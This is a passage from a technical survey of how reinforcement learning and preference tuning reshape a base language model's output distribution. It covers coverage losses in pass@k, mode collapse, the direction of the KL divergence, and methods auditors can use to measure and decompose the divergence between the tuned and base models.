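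Yue and colleagues also argue that the base model could already produce the trained model's reasoning. Their evidence is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. On two competition problems, the trained model's responses had perplexities under the base model similar to those of the base model's more typical responses. Two problems is a very small sample, and responses with similar averages per token can still have very different total probabilities. Over 1,000 tokens, the difference between perplexities of 1.20 and 1.22 comes to about 17 nats, or a factor of about 15 million in probability.

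### Solutions retained, lost and gained

An overall pass@k score combines gains on some questions with losses on others. Wu and colleagues therefore sorted questions by whether the base model, the trained model, both or neither produced a correct answer. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does the same for Qwen2.5-Math-7B after 20 passes through about 7,500 training problems, with no KL penalty. The last row of the table gives its counts on three benchmarks outside the training data.

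| Trained model | Attempts per question | Retained | Lost | New | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5B | 2,048 or 8,192 | 2,400 | 163 | 36 | 805 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7B | 2,048 or 8,192 | 2,715 | 56 | 28 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 2,048 or 8,192 | 2,685 | 86 | 26 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14B | 1,024 or 4,096 | 2,418 | 23 | 8 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 1,024 or 4,096 | 2,474 | 23 | 16 | 437 |
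| OLMo 2, 1B (mathematics only) | 256 | 761 | 104 | 83 | 599 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (Chen and colleagues) | 256 | 559 | 152 | 38 | 227 |

The trained models retained most solutions, and losses exceeded gains in every row. Some of these changes are sampling noise, since a question that a model solves once in 5,000 attempts can count as solved or unsolved by luck. If training had changed nothing, gains and losses would be equally likely. The imbalance for ProRL is far too large to be chance. The imbalance for Phi-4 is small enough to be chance, because 39 fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as 23 to 16 about a third of the time.

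Chen and colleagues' counts allow a stricter comparison, limited to questions answered correctly at least five times in 256 attempts. The base model had answered 32 of the 152 lost questions that often, while the trained model answered only three of the 38 new ones that often. The losses are clearly real, but many of the gains could be luck. The evidence for temporary gains is better. During training, the model solved 68 of the 265 questions that the base model had failed, each at two or more consecutive checkpoints.

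Individual tasks show both patterns. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised the single-attempt success rate from 12 to 96 per cent, and both models solved every problem within 2,048 attempts, as expected of a tilt towards correct answers. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL raised the single-attempt success rate from 4 to 28 per cent, but its coverage stayed at 30 per cent from two attempts to 1,024, while the base model's rose to 40 per cent. ProRL almost always gave the same answer to a given question, even when that answer was wrong.

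Even 8,192 failed attempts reveal little about a model's support. They show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the success rate is below about 1 in 2,700, but it could be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a trillion. Yue and colleagues point out that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomically large number of attempts.

The sampling settings can also create apparent discoveries. Both Yue's and Wu's groups kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 95 per cent of the probability at each step. If a solution needs a token with a probability of 2 per cent, this rule may discard the token every time, so the base model never produces the solution, however many samples are drawn. A tilt that raises the token to 20 per cent makes the solution possible to sample. It would then be counted as new, although the full base distribution already included it.

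### Evidence of real expansion

Some studies report gains too large to dismiss as noise. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that solved none of 100 synthetic test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. After staged reinforcement learning, the model solved all of them.

Such a result doesn't require new support. Zero successes in 12,800 attempts are compatible with an average success rate of up to about 1 in 4,300. Raising that rate to 99 per cent takes a λ of 13, or β = 0.077 with a pass/fail reward. If the true rate was one in a trillion, it takes a λ of 32. Either change would be an exponential tilt. It is more surprising that training found solutions to reward when the starting model produced none.

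*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) helps explain why results differ so much between studies. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only if pretraining had covered the task lightly and the training problems were just beyond what the model could do reliably. It did not raise pass@128 on familiar tasks that the base model could already solve. Synthetic puzzles are closer to the first case, and standard mathematics benchmarks are closer to the second.

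Chen and colleagues directly varied which problems the model was trained on. Training only on problems that the model failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Training only on problems that it already solved tended to lower pass@256. They then built a method that gives most weight to unsolved problems. It raised pass@256 on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, but that is only three more of the 30 questions, and on two larger benchmarks the change was 0.2 points or less. These results are stronger evidence that coverage need not fall than that it can rise substantially.

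Help from a stronger model changes which solutions training can find. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a small amount of teacher guidance on problems where every attempt fails, so that some attempts succeed and reinforcement learning can build on them. This raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary RLVR did. Yue and colleagues found that a seven-billion-parameter model trained on a stronger model's reasoning had consistently higher coverage than its base. The resulting models are still tilts of the base by their own log ratios, but the teacher's choices, as well as correctness, determine which solutions become more likely.

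It is less clear whether longer training would help. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argue that models first concentrate on the successful answers they already sample, then begin to explore once those answers are close to saturation. Wu and colleagues tracked a 300-step run that did not reach the later stage. Pass@256 on a set of olympiad problems fell from 88.0 to 79.7 per cent, and the number of questions lost rose from 22 at step 30 to 61 at the end.

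### Testing particular tilts

An auditor cannot tell from coverage alone which reweighting took place. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) directly tested one candidate, *power sampling*, on a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. RLVR had raised this model's pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. Power sampling aims to draw outputs with probability proportional to the fourth power of their base probability. This is an exponential tilt with the base model's log probability as the reward and λ = 3.

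Power sampling gave no consistent improvement on AIME. On an easier benchmark it raised accuracy from 71.1 to 73.5 per cent, while RLVR reached 84.4. Making likely responses even more likely is therefore a poor explanation of what training did. The test is imperfect because the sampler only approximates its target and because the share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12 to 22 per cent.

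By contrast, replacing about 4 per cent of the base model's tokens with the trained model's choices recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain. Even this few replacements can produce a very different response, because everything the base model writes afterwards depends on them.

The first word of an answer can test the rule that equally correct answers keep their proportions. The trained model consistently opened with "Alright", whereas the base model's openings varied. When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to begin with "Alright", its success rate rose from 10.0 to 13.2 per cent. On a problem with those two rates, even an infinitely strong tilt towards correctness would make the opening only 1.32 times as common, because that is how much more often it leads to a correct answer. The increase in the trained model was much larger. The comparison is indirect, since the AIME problems were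 not in the training data, but it suggests that training made the opening far more common than its contribution to the reward can explain.

### Small models and large ones

Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. A larger base model may give a correct solution a probability of 1 in 100 where a small one gives it 1 in a billion, and the same training method would then easily find and reward it. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model and report that it learned from fewer samples and reached a higher level of performance than a 104-billion-parameter version. They describe an early phase in which the range of solvable problems grew, followed by a long phase in which the model became more reliable within that range.

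Their recipe also differs from a single KL-penalised tilt. After a first stage with a penalty, they retrained the original base model on shortened versions of correct solutions from the first-stage model, then continued reinforcement learning without the penalty. The loss of coverage in the smaller models was found in particular training runs and at particular sampling budgets. It does not set a limit for the frontier systems of late 2026, whose base models can reach far more solutions before fine-tuning.

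## Why trained models depart from the ideal tilt

Many of the trained models in the experiments above lost solutions that an exact tilt towards correct answers would have kept. Either the network could not represent the tilt, or training settled on a model that scores worse than the tilt on the training objective. Other tuned models are narrow because the tilt itself is narrow. Since a larger network won't widen a narrow tilt and a better reward won't fix a poor optimiser, these causes need different remedies.

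### A network that cannot represent the tilt

A tilt assigns weights to whole responses, but a language model chooses one token at a time. To follow the tilt, the model has to choose each token according to how well the possible continuations will score. Dymetman cites a proof that, for some base models and simple pass/fail tests, no model that writes token by token can match the base model restricted to responses that pass.

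Dymetman also demonstrates the problem in an example small enough to calculate exactly. Each response has three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible responses. A response passes if its first and last tokens are the same. Nine responses pass, and the base model produces one of them about 35 per cent of the time. The tuned model is a *bigram* model, which chooses each token based only on the one before it. It therefore chooses the last token without using the first, so it cannot reproduce the filtered model.

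Dymetman trained this model on the usual penalised objective with different tilt strengths:

| λ | Entropy (nats) | Most common responses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | 000 (37%) |
| 5 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 10 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 100 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The entropy starts at about 3.1 nats near the base model, compared with about 2.0 for the filtered model. At λ = 5, three responses have 97 per cent of the probability. A bigram model can produce these three by copying the previous token, which guarantees that the last token matches the first. The filtered model gives about 49 per cent of its probability to the other six passing responses.

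The total variation distance between two models is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of responses. At large λ, the trained model is at a distance of about 0.67 from the filtered model, although Dymetman found another bigram model at a distance of 0.37. Across eight random base models, the average distance at λ = 50 was 0.70.

A model closer to the filtered model does not necessarily earn more reward. The bigram model that best covers the filtered model's responses passes only 39 per cent of the time, barely more than the base model. Bigram models therefore have to give up either variety or reliability. At λ = 100, one percentage point of pass rate offsets one nat of divergence, so the objective strongly favours reliability.

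The final narrowing from three responses to one was a failure of optimisation, not a limit of the network. Dymetman's figures imply that 000, 111 and 222 together have about 18 per cent of the base probability, and 000 alone about 12 per cent. A bigram model that produced all three in their base proportions would always pass and would diverge from the base by 1.7 nats, compared with 2.2 for a model that always produced 000. The three-response model would therefore have a higher penalised reward at every β, but gradient ascent failed to find it. At λ = 100, the two models differ by only 0.004 units of reward, which is a very weak signal for the optimiser.

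A shortfall caused by the network should persist across random seeds and longer training runs, but a larger network may reduce it. A more direct test is to train the network on exact samples from the target with ordinary supervised learning. In the earlier experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, GPT-2 trained this way still fell short when the target was texts containing "amazing".

### Two directions of fit

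When a network cannot match the target exactly, the best approximation depends on the direction of the KL divergence. KL-penalised training fits the model q to the target p by minimising KL(q||p), which averages over the model's responses. The opposite direction, KL(p||q), averages over the target's responses.

Suppose the target distribution gives "yes yes" and "no no" a probability of 49.5 per cent each, and the two mixed answers 0.5 per cent each. Suppose also that the network can only choose the two words independently, with the same chance of "yes" each time.

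| Chance of "yes" for each word | Mixed answers | KL(q‖p), in nats | KL(p‖q), in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 2% | 0.68 | 3.87 |

KL(q||p) is large when the model often produces something rare under the target, so it is lower for the model that nearly always answers "yes yes". KL(p||q) is large when the model rarely produces something common under the target, so it is lower for the coin flips, even though half of their answers are mixed.

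Reinforcement learning uses KL(q||p) because it requires samples only from the model in training. The opposite direction, KL(p||q), requires samples from the target, or weights that correct for their absence. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) classifies PPO as minimising KL(q||p), and Khalifa and colleagues' method as minimising KL(p||q). *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025), which studies image generators, also places DPO in the KL(p||q) direction, which favours coverage, and treats this as a drawback. But DPO trains only on the responses in its data set, so an auditor should not assume that a DPO-tuned model covers the whole target.

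GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that a sufficiently flexible network can reach the target by minimising the KL divergence in either direction. The direction matters only when the network or the optimiser fails to reach it. In the experiments in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023), training with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric compromise between the two directions, often ended closer to the target than training with KL divergence, even when closeness was measured by KL divergence. This is evidence that training does not always reach the target, because if it did, the choice of divergence would have made no difference.

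Training in the coverage direction, which minimises KL(data||q), also preserves only the behaviour its target contains. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) analyses a model that mixes an old behaviour with a new one. Suppose the two never overlap and the model already represents both perfectly, with the old behaviour in a share w of its responses. If the training data contain only the new behaviour, KL(data||q) is log[1/(1−w)]. This falls from 0.36 nats at w = 0.3 to zero at w = 0, so minimising it eliminates the old behaviour. Minimising KL(q||p) instead, with a target p that contains 30 per cent old behaviour, keeps the old behaviour at 30 per cent. An auditor therefore has to know both the direction and the target before blaming either for a loss of variety.

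### Training that stops short of the tilt

Dymetman also tested a model that sees both earlier tokens and can therefore represent the filtered model exactly. At large λ, gradient ascent from the base model still collapsed onto very few responses. Starting from the solution for a moderate λ substantially reduced the collapse. The gradients were exact, so neither the network nor sampling noise can explain the collapse, which must depend on the path that training took.

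Following the gradient can favour one correct answer over another. Suppose each response has its own adjustable score, and the probabilities come from exponentiating the scores and normalising. The gradient of the average reward with respect to a response's score is then the response's probability times its reward minus the average reward, that is, p × (r − average). Suppose also that correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, and that the base model gives one correct answer a probability of 20 per cent, another 10 per cent and a wrong answer 70 per cent. The average reward is 0.3, so the gradient is 0.14 for the more common correct answer and 0.07 for the rarer one.

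If training follows this gradient in tiny steps without a KL penalty, the ratio between the two correct answers grows from 2:1 to about 5:1 when the model is right 90 per cent of the time, and to about 14:1 at 99 per cent. An exact tilt would keep it at 2:1 throughout. A KL penalty pulls the ratio back towards 2:1, but the pull is proportional to β and may be too weak to matter during a training run.

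Sampling makes the problem worse. With 16 responses per prompt, a correct answer with a probability of 1 per cent is absent from 85 per cent of batches. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting feedback loop. Training reinforces common solutions more often, which makes them even more common, while rare ones stop appearing and receive almost no gradient. They prove that one solution takes over in an idealised version of this process.

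*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the average-reward objective and argues that a KL penalty only opposes the pressure to collapse. The three-answer example supports the narrower conclusion that this pressure comes from following the objective's gradient, since average reward is the same however probability is split between the two correct answers. With a penalty, the objective has a single optimum, where the two correct answers' probabilities are in a 2:1 ratio, but the optimiser may take a long time to reach it.

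Training can even destroy the behaviour it rewards. In one run by d'Aliberti and colleagues, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model initially solved 22.7 per cent of a set of algebra problems within eight attempts. During training, that figure rose to 36.5 per cent and then fell to zero, and none of the final 4,096 responses was correct. A tilt towards correctness cannot lower the pass rate, so the target cannot have caused the collapse. This was a single run, and the same recipe did not fail completely on the other tasks.

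Auditors can look for optimisation failures by comparing runs. Different random seeds may lead to different answers, and the relative odds of equally rewarded responses may change. The strongest evidence is a different set of weights for the same network that achieves a higher penalised reward, which proves that training did not find the optimum.

### A target that is already narrow

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that, under common settings, even perfect optimisation would produce a narrow model. When β is very small, trivial differences in reward determine which response dominates. With β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies a response's odds relative to another by e^100, or about 10^43. A response a million times rarer than another under the base model needs a reward advantage of only 0.014 to become equally likely.

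When correct solutions earn equal rewards, the tilt is as lopsided among them as the base model, whatever the value of β.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, arguing that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because the optimum gives every response some probability. The optimum does have full support, but that does not guarantee variety, because a response with relative odds of 1 in 10^43 will never appear in practice.

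GX-Chen and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to output either "1" or "2", with the same reward for both. With the ordinary KL penalty, every run but one collapsed onto a single answer, usually "1", which the base model already favoured. The ideal tilt never reverses the order of two equally rewarded answers, so it explains why "1" remained more likely, but not why any run would settle on "2". It also doesn't explain why the runs that settled on "1" stopped producing "2", unless the base model almost never produced it. At least part of the collapse in this experiment therefore looks like an optimisation failure.

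A narrow target can also misrepresent the people whose preferences it is based on. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers two responses, one preferred by 51 per cent of annotators and the other by 49 per cent. If the reward model captures this split exactly, the reward gap is only 0.04. If the base model gives the two responses equal probability, the tilt gives the more popular one a probability of 51 per cent at β = 1, 60 per cent at β = 0.1 and 98 per cent at β = 0.01. A better reward model would not prevent this near-disappearance of minority preferences, which Xiao and colleagues call *preference collapse*.

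The base model can distort the proportions too. If it gives the more popular response a probability of 20 per cent, the tilt at β = 1 raises that to just 20.6 per cent. Xiao and colleagues therefore replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, whose optimum gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r). In practice, they restrict this target to text that resembles natural language. Their method reduced the divergence between the tuned model and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

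Matching preferences in this way suits a question such as which drink to suggest, but is less attractive for a factual question that 49 per cent of annotators get wrong.

Sometimes the training code defines a different target altogether. GX-Chen and colleagues note that some methods penalise KL(a||q) instead of KL(q||a), and that implementations of GRPO may have done so by accident. The optimum is then

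β a(y|x) / (Λ − r(x,y))

where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to one. This is not an exponential tilt by the reward. With a pass/fail reward, a base pass rate of 10 per cent and β = 0.1, the usual penalty leads to an ideal pass rate of 99.96 per cent, and the reversed penalty to 91 per cent. An auditor who assumed the usual penalty would mistake a perfectly trained model for a failure.

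Before examining the tuned model, an auditor with the reward model and β can look for signs of a narrow target distribution by sampling responses from the base model and weighting each by exp(r/β). If a few responses have nearly all the weight, the objective itself may favour a narrow tuned model. However, the target may be broader than it looks, because the sample may have missed other responses with equally high rewards.

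### Changing the penalty or the objective

D'Aliberti and colleagues tested whether training preserves the base model's proportions among correct solutions. Their benchmark covers graph colouring, arithmetic, Python, algebra and meal planning. A program checks whether each response is correct and, if so, identifies which valid solution it uses. Their diversity score is the probability that two correct responses to the same problem use different solutions. An exact tilt towards correctness would leave this score unchanged on every problem.

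For a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the score fell in 14 of 15 comparisons across the five tasks and three training methods. The benchmark uses problems outside the training set and averages only over those with enough correct responses, so the set of problems can change during training. Even so, such a consistent fall is hard to reconcile with an exact tilt.

They then tried six KL penalties, from β = 0.001 to 0.3, on a model with half a billion parameters. On meal planning, diversity was 0.91 before training, zero after training without a penalty, and 0.93 after training with β = 0.3. With that penalty, the model solved 82.5 per cent of problems within eight attempts, compared with 79.7 per cent for a method designed to preserve diversity. On algebra, however, the model with the same penalty solved only 20.7 per cent of problems, compared with 81.6 per cent for the other method.

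The low algebra score may be consistent with the ideal tilt. At β = 0.3, the ideal tilt multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 28. A base success rate of 1 per cent should rise to 22 per cent, and a rate of 0.1 per cent to only 2.7 per cent. A penalty strong enough to preserve variety can prevent large gains on problems the base model rarely solves, even if training works perfectly.

The method designed to preserve diversity, called *replay*, stores one correct example of each solution found during training and keeps training on all of them equally often. For the half-billion-parameter model, replay raised average diversity from 0.004 to 0.37 and the share of problems solved within eight attempts by 34 percentage points. The same network could therefore earn much more reward than it did with ordinary training, which is strong evidence of an optimisation gap. But replay does not bring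 the model back to the tilt, because it moves the stored solutions towards equal shares rather than the base model's proportions.

Several other methods also change the target:

- GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the rewards of all responses above a quality threshold so that the target gives them equal probability. In the "1 or 2" experiment, many runs then produced both answers almost equally often. On creative questions, the method increased the number of distinct answers, but a measure of differences in meaning stayed below the base model's. For long texts, an exactly equal target would be risky, because strange strings that pass the threshold may far outnumber natural ones.
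- Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, add a loss that matches the model's relative probabilities within each batch to exponentiated rewards. On hard optimisation problems, solution quality rose from 40.1 to 43.9 per cent. They present the method as an approximation to the coverage direction, but it uses squared error and sees only responses that the model has already sampled. The result is therefore weak evidence about the direction of KL divergence.
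- Kruszewski and colleagues, whose work Dymetman summarises, aim at the filtered model with divergences that range between the two directions. Those closer to KL(p||q) gave more diversity, at some cost in precision. This is the most direct test of the three, because the target stays the same while the divergence changes.

### Comparing a trained model with the exact tilt

If the reward and β are known, the identity used to derive the tilt gives the departure from it as a single number:

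KL(q||p) = KL(q||a) − λE_q[r] + log Z

In the earlier example of raising a pass rate from 10 to 90 per cent, the tilt diverges from the base by 1.76 nats. A tuned model that passes 90 per cent of the time but diverges from the base by 5 nats is 3.24 nats from the tilt. This number measures the total departure, but we can't tell the cause from it.

The difficult term is log Z. An auditor can estimate Z by averaging exp(λr) over base responses, but a modest sample often misses the rare responses that contribute most. The estimate of log Z is then too low on average, which makes the tuned model look closer to the tilt than it is. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* gives lower and upper bounds on log Z, but the upper bound requires at least one exact sample from the target.

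The same work recommends also measuring KL(p||q), to detect responses that PPO has dropped. Suppose a tuned model never produces a set of responses that holds half of the tilt's probability, and produces the rest in the same proportions as the tilt. KL(q||p) is then only 0.69 nats, which is easy to overlook, but KL(p||q) is infinite.

Comparing two optimisers is easier but less informative. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) trained models on summarisation and dialogue, using PPO and a different algorithm for the same penalised objective. Both algorithms produced similar combinations of reward and divergence as the penalty varied. This makes a fault specific to PPO less likely, but both algorithms could miss the tilt by the same amount.

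We found no direct comparison between a chat model tuned with PPO or DPO and the exact tilt estimated by reweighting its base model's responses. The clearest evidence for each cause comes from toy models or tasks with checkable answers, so it is still unknown how much each cause contributes to the behaviour of large chat models.

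## Measuring the shift and testing whether chosen features explain it

An auditor with access to the base and tuned models can measure how far tuning moved the base, using only samples and their log probabilities. The auditor can then test whether a short list of features accounts for the shift by fitting a tilt to those features and calculating how much divergence the tilt leaves unexplained.

### Sampling and scoring

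The measurement has four steps:

1. Fix the prompts, the chat template and the sampling temperature, and use the same ones for both models.
2. Draw several responses to each prompt from the tuned model, and several from the base model.
3. Compute the log probability of every response under both models.
4. Average the log ratio over the tuned model's responses. This average is an estimate of KL(q||a).

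The base model's responses play no part in the fourth step, but the auditor will need them to fit the tilt.

The choice of prompts can change the result more than anything else. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes a reasoning model that safety training moved far from its base throughout its responses to safety prompts, but hardly at all on general prompts. If a model diverges by 10 nats on safety prompts and 0.1 nats on the rest, the average is 0.6 nats when 5 per cent of the prompts concern safety and 5.05 nats when half do. A single average is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of prompts, so it is better to report the divergence for each type separately.

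Responses sampled at a temperature of 0.7 have to be scored at 0.7 too, because temperature changes the distributions being compared. Settings that discard unlikely tokens cause more trouble, since the base model may give zero probability to a token that the tuned model used, which makes the estimate infinite. Capping the length is safer because the divergence over the first 500 tokens cannot exceed the divergence over the whole response, so it is a valid lower bound. Small scoring errors also add up over long responses. A consistent error of 0.001 nats per token comes to 2 nats over 2,000 tokens, which is a good reason to score both models with the same software.

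### Noise in the estimate

In the earlier example with lists and warnings, 40 per cent of the base model's responses contain neither, 30 per cent only a list, 20 per cent only a warning and 10 per cent both. Suppose the tuned model's shares are 30, 20, 10 and 40 per cent, in the same order. For now, we treat each kind as a single response. The log ratios of the tuned shares to the base shares are −0.29, −0.41, −0.69 and 1.39, and their average, weighted by the tuned shares, is 0.318 nats.

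Three of the four log ratios are negative, and those three responses make up 60 per cent of the tuned model's output. An estimate from a single response is therefore negative more often than not, even though the true divergence is never negative. The log ratio has a standard deviation of 0.88, so averaging over 100 responses gives a standard error of 0.09, and averaging over 10,000 gives 0.009.

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) compares several ways to reduce this noise. A popular one adds a(y|x)/q(y|x) − 1 to each log ratio. The extra term averages zero and keeps every estimate from going negative. This works well when the two models are close. But if a response has a probability of 1 per cent under the base model and one in a million under the tuned model, the term adds about 10,000 nats on the rare occasions when that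 response is sampled.

At each position, the plain estimator takes the log ratio of the two models' probabilities for the token that the tuned model drew. The paper's improved estimator instead calculates the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions, summing over the whole vocabulary, and then adds up these divergences along the response. Statisticians call this replacement Rao–Blackwellization. The result is correct on average, is never negative and has a variance no larger than the plain estimator's. It takes little extra computation because both models already produce these distributions.

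Suppose the model in the example first decides whether to write a list and then whether to add a warning. The tuned model writes a list 60 per cent of the time and the base model 40 per cent, a divergence of 0.081 nats. After a list, the tuned model adds a warning 67 per cent of the time and the base model 25 per cent, a divergence of 0.384 nats. Without a list, the rates are 25 and 33 per cent, a divergence of 0.016 nats. Averaging the last two divergences, weighted by how often the tuned model does and doesn't write a list, gives 0.237 nats. Adding the 0.081 nats from the first decision gives a total of 0.318 nats.

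Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on a GPT-2 model that writes film reviews, before and after DPO training for positive sentiment. They used 512 prompts and drew 4,000 responses to each.

| Estimator | Lists and warnings, one response (nats) | Film reviews, one response per prompt (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Average log ratio | 0.318 ± 0.88 | 6.76 ± 0.16 |
| With the a/q − 1 term | 0.318 ± 0.27 | 6.28 ± 2.54 |
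| Exact next-token divergences | 0.318 ± 0.18 | 6.76 ± 0.11 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations. They are small for the film reviews because each estimate averages over all the prompts. The exact method roughly halved the variance there, as doubling the number of responses would. The popular correction was by far the noisiest, and numerical problems also biased its average downwards.

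### Where in a response the shift appears

The next-token divergences also show where in the text the change occurs. In an early comparison, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) generated 1,000 responses with Llama 2's chat model and looked up each token's rank in the pretrained model's predictions. The token ranked first 77.7 per cent of the time and in the top three 92.2 per cent of the time. Most of the displaced tokens were stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and the openings of safety disclaimers. These figures combine the effects of supervised and preference tuning.

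Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, isolated the effect of the preference stage by comparing a DPO-tuned Llama 3 model with the supervised model it started from. The divergence between the two was high in the first few tokens and then dropped. They also drew only the opening tokens from the DPO model and the rest from the supervised one. This gave more reward for the same divergence than blending the two models at every token.

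Fine-tuning can change the later text of a response even where the divergences are small, because each term compares the two models after the same prefix, which the tuned model wrote. For example, the base model may rarely open with "I'm sorry", but once a response starts that way, the base model will usually go on to refuse too, so the rest of the refusal adds little divergence.

The most detailed recent comparisons concern reinforcement learning for mathematics. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between Qwen2.5-32B and two tuned versions of it at every token. The divergence was close to zero at more than 98 per cent of positions for the more tightly constrained training recipe, and at more than 83 per cent for DAPO, which has no KL penalty. It was highest at the start of responses and rose slightly again near the end. Where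 the models differed, the tuned model's top-ranked token was among the base model's top three more than 80 per cent of the time.

These few positions have a large effect on performance. In the earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a small share of the tuned model's tokens gave the base model most of the gain. The Qwen team also ran the swap in reverse, generating answers with the more constrained model but letting the base model choose about 29 tokens per response. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 25.5 per cent to the base model's level of about 8 per cent.

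Whether fine-tuning produces sparse changes depends on the training method. *Sparse but Critical* finds much denser changes after supervised fine-tuning. *The Imitation Game* (2026) does too, reporting that supervised training shifted many formatting and descriptive words that GRPO left alone. Reinforcement learning can also produce widespread changes. The method in *Rebellious Student* (2026), which reverses a teacher model's signals to encourage exploration, altered far more positions than GRPO did. It also made tokens with a base probability below 0.001 the model's first choice more than ten times as often as GRPO did.

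Counting changed positions can misrepresent the size of the shift. The Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed about 0.69 nats, so it hides how extreme the largest changes are. Many tiny changes can also add up to more than a few larger ones. In a 2,000-token response, 1,960 nearly unchanged tokens with a KL divergence of 0.005 nats each contribute 9.8 nats, while 40 clearly changed tokens with 0.2 nats each contribute 8 nats.

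Auditors also can't learn much about behaviour from the divergent tokens. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) searched for the tokens on which two models disagreed most, and mainly found differences in formatting. To find out whether the tuned model refuses more or flatters more, auditors have to define features of whole responses and test them.

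### Fitting the tilt and splitting the total

One way to fit the tilt is the moment-matching method described earlier, which Khalifa and colleagues used to build targets for training. Here the targets are the tuned model's own feature averages, m. Fuller and colleagues give a convenient form of the problem, which is to choose λ to minimise

log Z(λ) − λ·m

The lowest value of this function is minus KL(p||a), where p is the fitted tilt, so the same calculation gives the multipliers and the amount of divergence that the features explain. The Pythagorean relation then gives the residual by subtraction:

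KL(q||p) = KL(q||a) − KL(p||a)

In the example, 60 per cent of the tuned model's responses contain a list and 50 per cent contain a warning. These are the targets from the earlier calculation, so the multipliers are again 0.900 and 0.937.

| Response contains | Base | Fitted tilt | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.4 | 0.176 | 0.3 |
| List only | 0.3 | 0.324 | 0.2 |
| Warning only | 0.2 | 0.224 | 0.1 |
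| Both | 0.1 | 0.276 | 0.4 |

The two features explain 0.186 of the 0.318 nats, or 59 per cent of the shift, leaving a residual of 0.132. In the table, the tuned model combines lists with warnings much more often than the fitted tilt does, and uses either one alone less often, which suggests that the tilt is missing an interaction between the two.

Adding "contains both" as a third feature brings the residual to zero, with multipliers of −0.12 for a list, −0.41 for a warning and 2.20 for the combination. In this fit, tuning made lists and warnings each slightly less likely alone and favoured only the combination, whereas the two-feature fit suggested that it favoured them separately. A small residual is informative only when the features could have failed to produce it. Three features can reproduce any distribution over four kinds of response, so the zero residual is not evidence for this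 account.

The second way to fit the tilt, which needs no log probabilities, is to train a classifier to tell the two models' responses apart. The auditor takes equal numbers of responses from each model and uses logistic regression to predict from the features which model wrote each one. Tallman and West point out that the log odds between a tilted distribution and its base are linear in the features, which is the form logistic regression assumes. If the features are complete, the coefficients are the multipliers and the intercept is −log Z.

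With incomplete features, moment matching and logistic regression disagree. In the example, logistic regression on lists and warnings gives multipliers of 0.69 and 0.73. The resulting tilt produces lists 55 per cent of the time and warnings 45 per cent, short of the tuned model's rates, and leaves a residual of 0.142 nats. The simple split also fails, and a more general identity from Dymetman adds a third term, which multiplies each remaining gap in the averages by its multiplier. The total is then the sum of 0.110 nats for the fitted tilt's divergence from the base, 0.142 for the residual and 0.066 for the gaps. Moment matching is therefore better for reporting an explained share. Logistic regression is a useful check, because the features are incomplete if the two sets of multipliers differ by more than sampling error.

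Both methods fail when a feature appears in all of the tuned model's sampled responses or in none. Smith and colleagues note that no finite tilt produces a rate of exactly 0 or 1. Guo and colleagues avoided the problem in their study of hints by adding half a count to each outcome, so 0 occurrences in 500 responses counts as a rate of about 0.1 per cent.

### Comparing responses with equal features

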